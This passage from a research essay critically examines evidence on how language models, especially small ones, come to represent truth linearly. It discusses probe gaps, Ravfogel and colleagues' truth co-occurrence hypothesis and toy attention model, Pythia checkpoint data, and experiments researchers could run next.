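Three of the six comparisons fit. Most of the changes are so small that they may be sampling error. The exception is Gemma, whose gap almost disappeared while its know-rate stayed about the same. So instruction tuning can change how well a single direction works without any gain in knowledge.

Comparing datasets on Qwen2.5-1.5B gives no stronger evidence. The gap is 0.051 on common facts and 0.062 on CounterFact, and Vicidomini takes the larger gap on CounterFact as a sign that truth is more spread out when the model knows less. But the single direction scores 0.938 on common facts, and no probe can score above 1, so the gap there could not have exceeded 0.062 however the model represents truth.

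The gap is also a poor measure in principle. A model that knew nothing would score 0.5 with both methods, so it would have no gap and its representation of truth would count as perfectly one-dimensional. OLMo-2-1B comes closest to this case, with a gap of 0.028, the second smallest of the 14.

Superposition as Elhage and colleagues describe it wouldn't have this effect either. In their toy models, each feature has its own direction, and interference comes from overlap with other features. Vicidomini uses the term for a single property that breaks up over many directions when knowledge is missing. As evidence, he plots the hidden states of true and false statements and finds that they overlap heavily. The distance between the two groups' centres is about half the spread within them, with ratios of 0.55 for CounterFact, 0.51 for TruthfulQA and 0.48 for a mixture. All three sets combine facts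 the model has learned with facts it hasn't, so we can't tell from the ratios whether the unknown facts cause the overlap.

The simpler explanation is that a model has no truth signal to spread for a fact it never learned. Both explanations predict overlap on unknown facts, but they differ in what a better method could recover. A researcher could split the 250 CounterFact pairs by whether the model completes the fact correctly (about 80 known and 170 unknown pairs for Qwen2.5-1.5B) and score the full probe on each group. A score near 0.5 on the unknown pairs would mean that they have no linearly readable signal. A clearly higher score would show that the model has some information about facts it can't produce, though this could be partial knowledge, such as that the answer isn't Korean, rather than superposition. Running the same test on models of different widths would also show whether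 room matters, because interference should lower the narrow models' scores even on known facts.

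## Why would training produce a representation of truth, and could small models miss it?

A small model could learn a fact and have room to represent it, yet still not mark statements about it as true or false. Training rewards a base model only for predicting the next token. If many people write the same falsehood, a good predictor will give it a high probability. *TruthfulQA* (2021) introduced a dataset of questions on which larger models were generally less truthful. Even with a prompt designed to help, GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, answered only 58% truthfully, compared with 94% for people. Models have improved a great deal since then, but base models are still trained to predict text.

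Probes for truth that work on a trained model fail when its parameters are replaced with random numbers, so training produces the truth directions. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose a reason in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*. If true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, a model can better predict the rest of a text by tracking whether it has been true so far.

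### Do falsehoods occur together?

An article that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to go on to call the Earth flat. Ravfogel and colleagues call this the truth co-occurrence hypothesis. It is related to an earlier idea that models learn to imitate different kinds of writer, some more truthful than others, and recognise them by their style, but it doesn't require a difference in style.

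To support the hypothesis, Ravfogel and colleagues counted events in a corpus whose annotators had marked each event as certain, possible or certainly false. Of the 71,274 events marked certain or certainly false, 2.09% were certainly false. If false events were scattered at random, two events from the same article would both be false in 0.044% of cases, but the actual figure was 0.090%. If one event in an article is false, the chance that another is false rises from about 2% to about 4%.

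However, the label "certainly false" means that an event did not happen according to the text, not that a statement is false. Li, Peng and colleagues (2024), who introduced the corpus in *MAVEN-Fact*, told annotators to judge each event only from the text. The sentence "The bomb did not explode" contains a "certainly false" event but may well be true. An article about a failed attack would contain several such events. Ravfogel and colleagues also describe the documents as news articles, but they are introductions to English Wikipedia articles, taken from the *MAVEN* dataset (2020), and outright falsehoods should be rare in them.

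So the figures show clustering among events that didn't happen, which is different from the hypothesis. The hypothesis is still plausible, because some writers and websites are much less reliable than others. Researchers could test it directly with fact-checked claims grouped by the page they came from.

### What a model gains by tracking truth

Ravfogel and colleagues then built an artificial language in which the hypothesis holds by design. Every text has four tokens: a subject $x$, an attribute $y$, a second subject $x'$ and a second attribute $y'$. Each subject has one correct attribute, $g(x)$. A true text might be "France Paris Japan Tokyo".

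For each text, a hidden variable $T$ is 1 with probability $\rho$, the truth rate, and 0 otherwise. If $T = 1$, both attributes are correct. If $T = 0$, both are drawn at random from the set of all attributes, $\mathcal{A}$. A model given "France Rome" can therefore predict that the attribute after "Japan" will be random too.

A model that ignores this clue does best by giving the correct second attribute a probability of

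$$\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{|\mathcal{A}|}$$

and every other attribute $(1-\rho)/|\mathcal{A}|$. A model that infers $T$ can be certain in true texts and spread its probability evenly in false ones. When there are many attributes, inferring $T$ saves $\log_2(1/\rho)$ bits in a true text and $\log_2(1/(1-\rho))$ bits in a false one. The average saving is the binary entropy of the truth rate:

$$H_2(\rho) = \rho \log_2\frac{1}{\rho} + (1-\rho)\log_2\frac{1}{1-\rho}$$

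| Truth rate | Saved in true texts | Saved in false texts | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.066 | 0.081 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 | 0.011 |

The middle columns show how much each kind of text contributes to the average. At a truth rate of 0.5, tracking truth saves a full bit on the second attribute, the largest saving possible. At 0.99 it saves only about 0.08 bits, and more than four fifths of that comes from the 1% of texts that are false. When false texts are this rare, a model that gains little from predicting rare texts better also gains little from tracking truth.

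In real text the incentive is probably much weaker, because one false statement doesn't guarantee another. The Wikipedia figures imply that the label of one event provides about 0.0003 bits of information about the label of another in the same article, compared with 0.15 bits if the two always matched. An article contains about 24 labelled events on average, so the clues add up, but any improvement in prediction applies only to the few tokens that complete a factual statement. These labels are a poor stand-in for falsehood, so the figure can only suggest how far the artificial language may exaggerate the incentive.

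### How one layer detects a mismatch

The simplest model that Ravfogel and colleagues analyse has one attention layer and no MLP. At each token, the layer averages a contribution from every token so far, and a learned matrix $W$ determines what each token contributes. Each token has one direction $e$ as an input and another direction $u$ as a possible prediction, and the directions for all tokens are at right angles to each other.

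After training, a subject adds its correct attribute to the prediction and subtracts itself. An attribute does the reverse, subtracting itself from the prediction and adding the subject it belongs to, written $g^{-1}(y)$. Apart from effects of token position, the two contributions add up to

$$W(e_x + e_y) = \beta_1 u_{g(x)} - \beta_2 u_y - \alpha_1 e_x + \alpha_2 e_{g^{-1}(y)}$$

where the four coefficients are positive. Suppose they all equal 1. For "France Paris", the layer adds Paris and subtracts Paris, subtracts France and adds France, and nothing is left. For "France Rome", it adds Paris, subtracts Rome, subtracts France and adds Italy. None of these cancel, and the result has a squared length of 4. The layer has compared the attribute it stored with the one it read.

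A linear probe can't use this result yet, because the leftover vector points in a different direction for every false pair. "France Paris" and "Italy Rome" contain the same four tokens as "France Rome" and "Italy Paris", so the contributions of the two true pairs have the same sum as those of the two false pairs. Any weighted sum of coordinates therefore gives the true pairs the same total score as the false pairs, and can't put both true pairs above a threshold and both false pairs below it.

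Normalisation solves this problem by dividing each hidden state by its length. Besides the comparison, the state at the attribute contains two fixed parts of length 1, one for the token itself and one for its position. The layer averages over two tokens, so the comparison's squared length of 4 shrinks to 1. If the contributions of the position markers cancel, the squared length of the whole state is 2 for a true pair and 3 for a false pair. After division, the position coordinate is

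$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.71 \text{ for every true pair}, \qquad \frac{1}{\sqrt{3}} \approx 0.58 \text{ for every false pair}$$

A threshold of 0.64 on this one coordinate now separates all true pairs from all false ones. The mismatch changed the length of the state, and normalisation turned the difference in length into a difference along a fixed direction.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that, with weights of this form, no linear separator exists at the attribute without normalisation, and that one exists with normalisation as long as $\alpha_1\alpha_2 + \beta_1\beta_2$ is not zero. Their proof leaves out the averaging over two tokens when it computes the lengths. The separator still exists when this is corrected, but the margin they give is too wide (0.15 in this example instead of 0.065).

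Another theorem describes the model's next prediction. After "France Paris Japan", the Paris terms cancel and Tokyo gets the highest score, by a margin that grows with the smaller of $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. After "France Rome Japan", nothing cancels the Paris term, so Paris and Tokyo tie, and dividing by a greater length also flattens the whole distribution. The model's predictions are therefore more confident after a true pair than after a false one, which lowers its loss.

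This mechanism compares words, and the artificial language has no word for "not", so it can explain only the feature that reverses under negation. It doesn't explain how a model could combine this feature with negation to get a general truth direction, although training on real text may favor this combination.

### Facts first, truth later

To see when the direction appears, Ravfogel and colleagues trained a model with one attention layer and a width of 256 on 512 facts, at a truth rate of 0.99. This time training could change every part of the model, including its attention and token vectors. During training, they tested linear probes on equal numbers of true and false texts.

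The model learned the facts within 1,000 batches of 128 texts. At that point, it gave the correct second attribute a probability of about 1 in both true and false texts. The truth direction appeared abruptly after about 7,500 batches, or roughly a million texts, and at about the same time the model became less confident after a false pair. By then it had seen each fact roughly 3,700 times, compared with 500 times or fewer when it first learned them.

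It makes sense that the model learns facts first, because without them it has nothing to compare the text with. A third theorem shows the same order in a simplified model. One large training step stores the facts, another makes the model subtract each subject's representation, and attributes start to contribute only in a further step that trains on the second attribute. This explains why the representation of truth forms after the facts are stored, but not why it takes more than seven times as long.

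A higher truth rate delayed the direction, but it still appeared at 0.999, where it saves only 0.011 bits. At a rate of exactly 1 it never appeared, because the model could learn where to attend and learned to ignore the first pair. The direction also appeared with various numbers of facts and widths, but not at a width of 32. The narrowest of Vicidomini's models has a width of 896, though it also has far more than a few hundred facts to represent.

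The signal was much stronger at the second subject than at the end of the first pair. The model uses the truth of the first pair only to predict the second attribute, so it can delay the comparison until then. In four of five training runs with three-layer models, the model computed truth at the first attribute and copied it to the second subject, so where truth is readable can depend on the random starting weights. A probe at the end of an isolated statement could miss a signal that would form one token later. If a small model scores low, it would be worth adding the start of another statement and probing there too.

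### From the toy model to language models

Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the training with sentences from CounterFact. Each text joined two true sentences or two false ones. The models were still tiny, with a width of 256 and two, five or nine layers, but they had MLPs and two attention heads per layer. They again learned the facts quickly and a truth direction more slowly. By the end of training, a linear probe on the last layer separated true from false texts almost perfectly. Each model learned only one kind of fact, such as where people work, so the experiment doesn't test transfer to other kinds.

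It does show that small transformers can learn a truth direction from natural sentences when doing so greatly helps them predict the training data. It is harder to establish whether ordinary web text provides enough of this benefit. In Llama-3-8B, the correct answer in a statement about someone's language was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones. The hypothesis predicts this, but so does the simpler explanation that the model continues any pattern it sees. Shifting hidden states along the direction from the average false state to the average true one tended to make the correct answer more probable, even after false sentences. This suggests that the model uses this direction or something correlated with it.

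The most relevant evidence comes from checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. Ravfogel and colleagues tested checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B on groups of four CounterFact statements. They measured how often the model completed the last statement correctly, how much more uncertain it was after false statements than after true ones, and how well a probe detected whether the preceding statements were true. The table adds the number of training tokens, calculated from the batch size given in *Measuring Task-Agnostic Training Data Influence Across Language Model Pretraining* (2026).

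| Step | Tokens (billions) | Facts completed | Extra uncertainty after false statements | Probe AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.001 | 0.383 |
| 1,000 | 2 | 0.6% | 0.005 | 0.467 |
| 3,000 | 6 | 24.2% | 0.219 | 0.587 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 43.5% | 0.217 | 0.648 |
| 10,000 | 21 | 54.7% | 0.286 | 0.667 |
| 20,000 | 42 | 65.5% | 0.355 | 0.754 |
| 80,000 | 168 | 82.2% | 0.419 | 0.799 |
| 143,000 | 300 | 87.5% | 0.518 | 0.831 |

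The score of 0.383 at step 0, before the model had learned anything, suggests that these AUROCs are quite noisy.

The probe scores only weakly support Ravfogel and colleagues' view that learning here resembles the two phases, with fact completion rising quickly and the other measures more gradually. By step 5,000, the model completed half as many facts as at the end, and the probe had reached 45% of its final lead over chance. By step 20,000, the figures were 75% and 77%. The two measures rose almost together, without anything close to the sevenfold delay in the toy model. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that the probe improves before the model has finished learning facts, and suggest that this is because new facts keep appearing throughout training.

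The toy mechanism also doesn't carry over directly to Pythia-6.9B. The paper found no sign there that normalisation makes truth linearly readable, and the signal instead builds up gradually over many layers. The paper presents its mechanism as one possible route among several. Its results support the general idea that a model can learn truth because it helps with prediction much more than they support this particular circuit.

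### Truth or the usual answer?

In the toy language, the true attribute is the one that appears most often with its subject, and false attributes are random. But people who share a popular misconception give the same false answer. If most texts in the training data repeated that answer, the model would store it, and the comparison would mark it as true.

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested how much this matters for what models write. He trained models from scratch on mathematical problems with both correct and incorrect solutions, and measured how much probability they gave to the correct one:

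$$\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{correct}) + \sum_i P(\text{false}_i)}$$

The sum covers every error that the process for creating wrong solutions could have produced. A model that only reproduced the frequencies in its training data would score about 50%. With random errors, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%. The same model scored 87.4% on the usual test, which compares the correct solution with a single wrong one. That figure is inflated because the model divides its probability among many possible errors, so the correct solution is often more probable than any single error.

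Larger models, with up to 3 billion parameters, had the following scores. In the last column, the error followed a pattern that the model could learn from one digit in the problem.

| Parameters | Random errors | One consistent false rule | Learnable pattern of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 418 million | 56.8% | 50.2% | 44.7% |
| 1.12 billion | 55.5% | 49.5% | 43.8% |
| 3.08 billion | 56.6% | 49.3% | 43.7% |

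The models slightly preferred correct solutions when the errors were unpredictable, but not when the errors followed one consistent rule. Even when the score was below 50%, the correct solution was more probable than the particular error used in the training data (65% against 35% in a model with 474 million parameters), so a low score doesn't mean that the models preferred the false answer. Model size made almost no difference in this range. Below 86 million parameters the results are unclear, because the smallest models assigned much of their probability to errors that never occurred in the training data.

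Krestnikov measured outputs rather than probing hidden states, and his data is mainly mathematical, but the results fit the view that training rewards regularity. A truth direction learned from predicting text may mark whether a statement agrees with what the training text usually asserts. For capitals and chemical symbols, such agreement is nearly the same as truth, and researchers most often test probes on these facts.

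### Could a small model have facts but no truth direction?

The toy model suggests two ways a small model could fail to represent truth. If tracking truth reduces the loss by a small fraction of a bit on a small share of tokens, a model with limited capacity may use that capacity for features that reduce the loss more. If models also learn the truth direction after they learn facts, a model whose training ends early may have learned the facts but not the direction. Both are inferences, and Ravfogel and colleagues did not show that either happens in a small language model.

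Their own results also count against size as the cause, since a single layer with a width of 256 was enough to learn the direction, and every current small model is far larger. On Villuri and colleagues' logic task, the output margin of the base version of Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.91, so the model had learned to separate valid from invalid conclusions from ordinary pretraining, before any instruction tuning. Validity is a different property from factual truth, but it also requires comparing a statement with other information. Linear probes provide more direct evidence, since they detected truth above chance in all 14 of Vicidomini's models.

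Marks and Tegmark argue that larger models develop more abstract truth representations. Limited training could produce a similar pattern if the smaller models had also learned less from their data. At step 5,000 of training, Pythia-6.9B completed 43.5% of facts and its probe scored 0.648. The fully trained Llama-3.2-1B completed only 36% of Vicidomini's facts, yet its probe scored 0.831. The comparison is rough because the two tests use different prompts and their probes classify different things, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that size matters more than training.

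OLMo-2-1B is the best candidate for a small model that has learned facts but has only a weak truth direction, because its probe score is unusually low for the number of facts it completes. Short training can't easily explain the low score. According to *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), the final model was trained on about 2.2 trillion tokens, more than seven times as many as Pythia-6.9B. OLMo-2's unusual placement of normalisation might matter, since normalisation makes truth readable in the toy model, but Ravfogel and colleagues found no such role for it in Pythia-6.9B.

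### What checkpoints could show

Saved checkpoints let researchers study the effect of training length without changing the size of the model. In *Towards Tracing Trustworthiness Dynamics*, Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes on all 360 checkpoints of Amber, a 7-billion-parameter model, using true and false answers from TruthfulQA. The probes' accuracy rose early in training and then fluctuated. They saw a similar early rise in OLMo-7B.

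The direction was already useful halfway through pretraining. Qian and colleagues computed a difference of means from the halfway checkpoint and added it to the hidden states of AmberChat, the finished chat model. This raised the share of truthful answers from 39% to 73%, while a direction from AmberChat itself raised it to 70%. These results are some evidence against a very late truth phase, at least in a model of that size. However, Qian and colleagues split the statements at random, so answers to the same question could appear in both the training and test data, and a probe may have picked up on the style of the answers.

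Other properties seem to appear much earlier in training than truth. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, a 2026 study of Pythia checkpoints, measured how strongly a concept is being learned during training. In Pythia-1B, this measure peaked mostly between steps 64 and 1,000 for tasks such as identifying parts of speech and names. At step 1,000, the truth probe on Pythia-6.9B was still at chance. The measures and model sizes differ, but the order is plausible because grammar helps predict nearly every token and doesn't require stored facts.

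How often a fact appears in the training data may matter more than the number of training steps. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) found that linear representations of relations, such as the one between a country and its capital, form when the two terms appear together often enough in the training data. It also notes that this effect is hard to separate from the model becoming more accurate. If truth directions behave similarly, a model could lack one for rare facts even after a long training run.

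None of these studies follows a truth probe through the training of a small model. The Pythia models are well suited to this because they range from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, were all trained on 300 billion tokens, and have 154 checkpoints each. Some sizes have repeated runs with different random starting weights, which would show how much of any difference is due to chance. The work requires modest computing power. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* used 37 early checkpoints of OLMo-2-1B and several of a 7-billion-parameter model, and its main experiments took about six hours on Apple hardware.

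The most informative comparison would match checkpoints by how many facts they complete correctly instead of by training step. A researcher could take the 1.4-billion-parameter and 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia models at points where both correctly complete, say, 60% of the same set of facts about capitals, and compare their probe scores on the facts both complete correctly. Equal scores would mean that the smaller model has no special difficulty representing truth. If the smaller model scored lower, later checkpoints would show whether it catches up with more training, as expected if the representation forms in a late phase, or stays behind.
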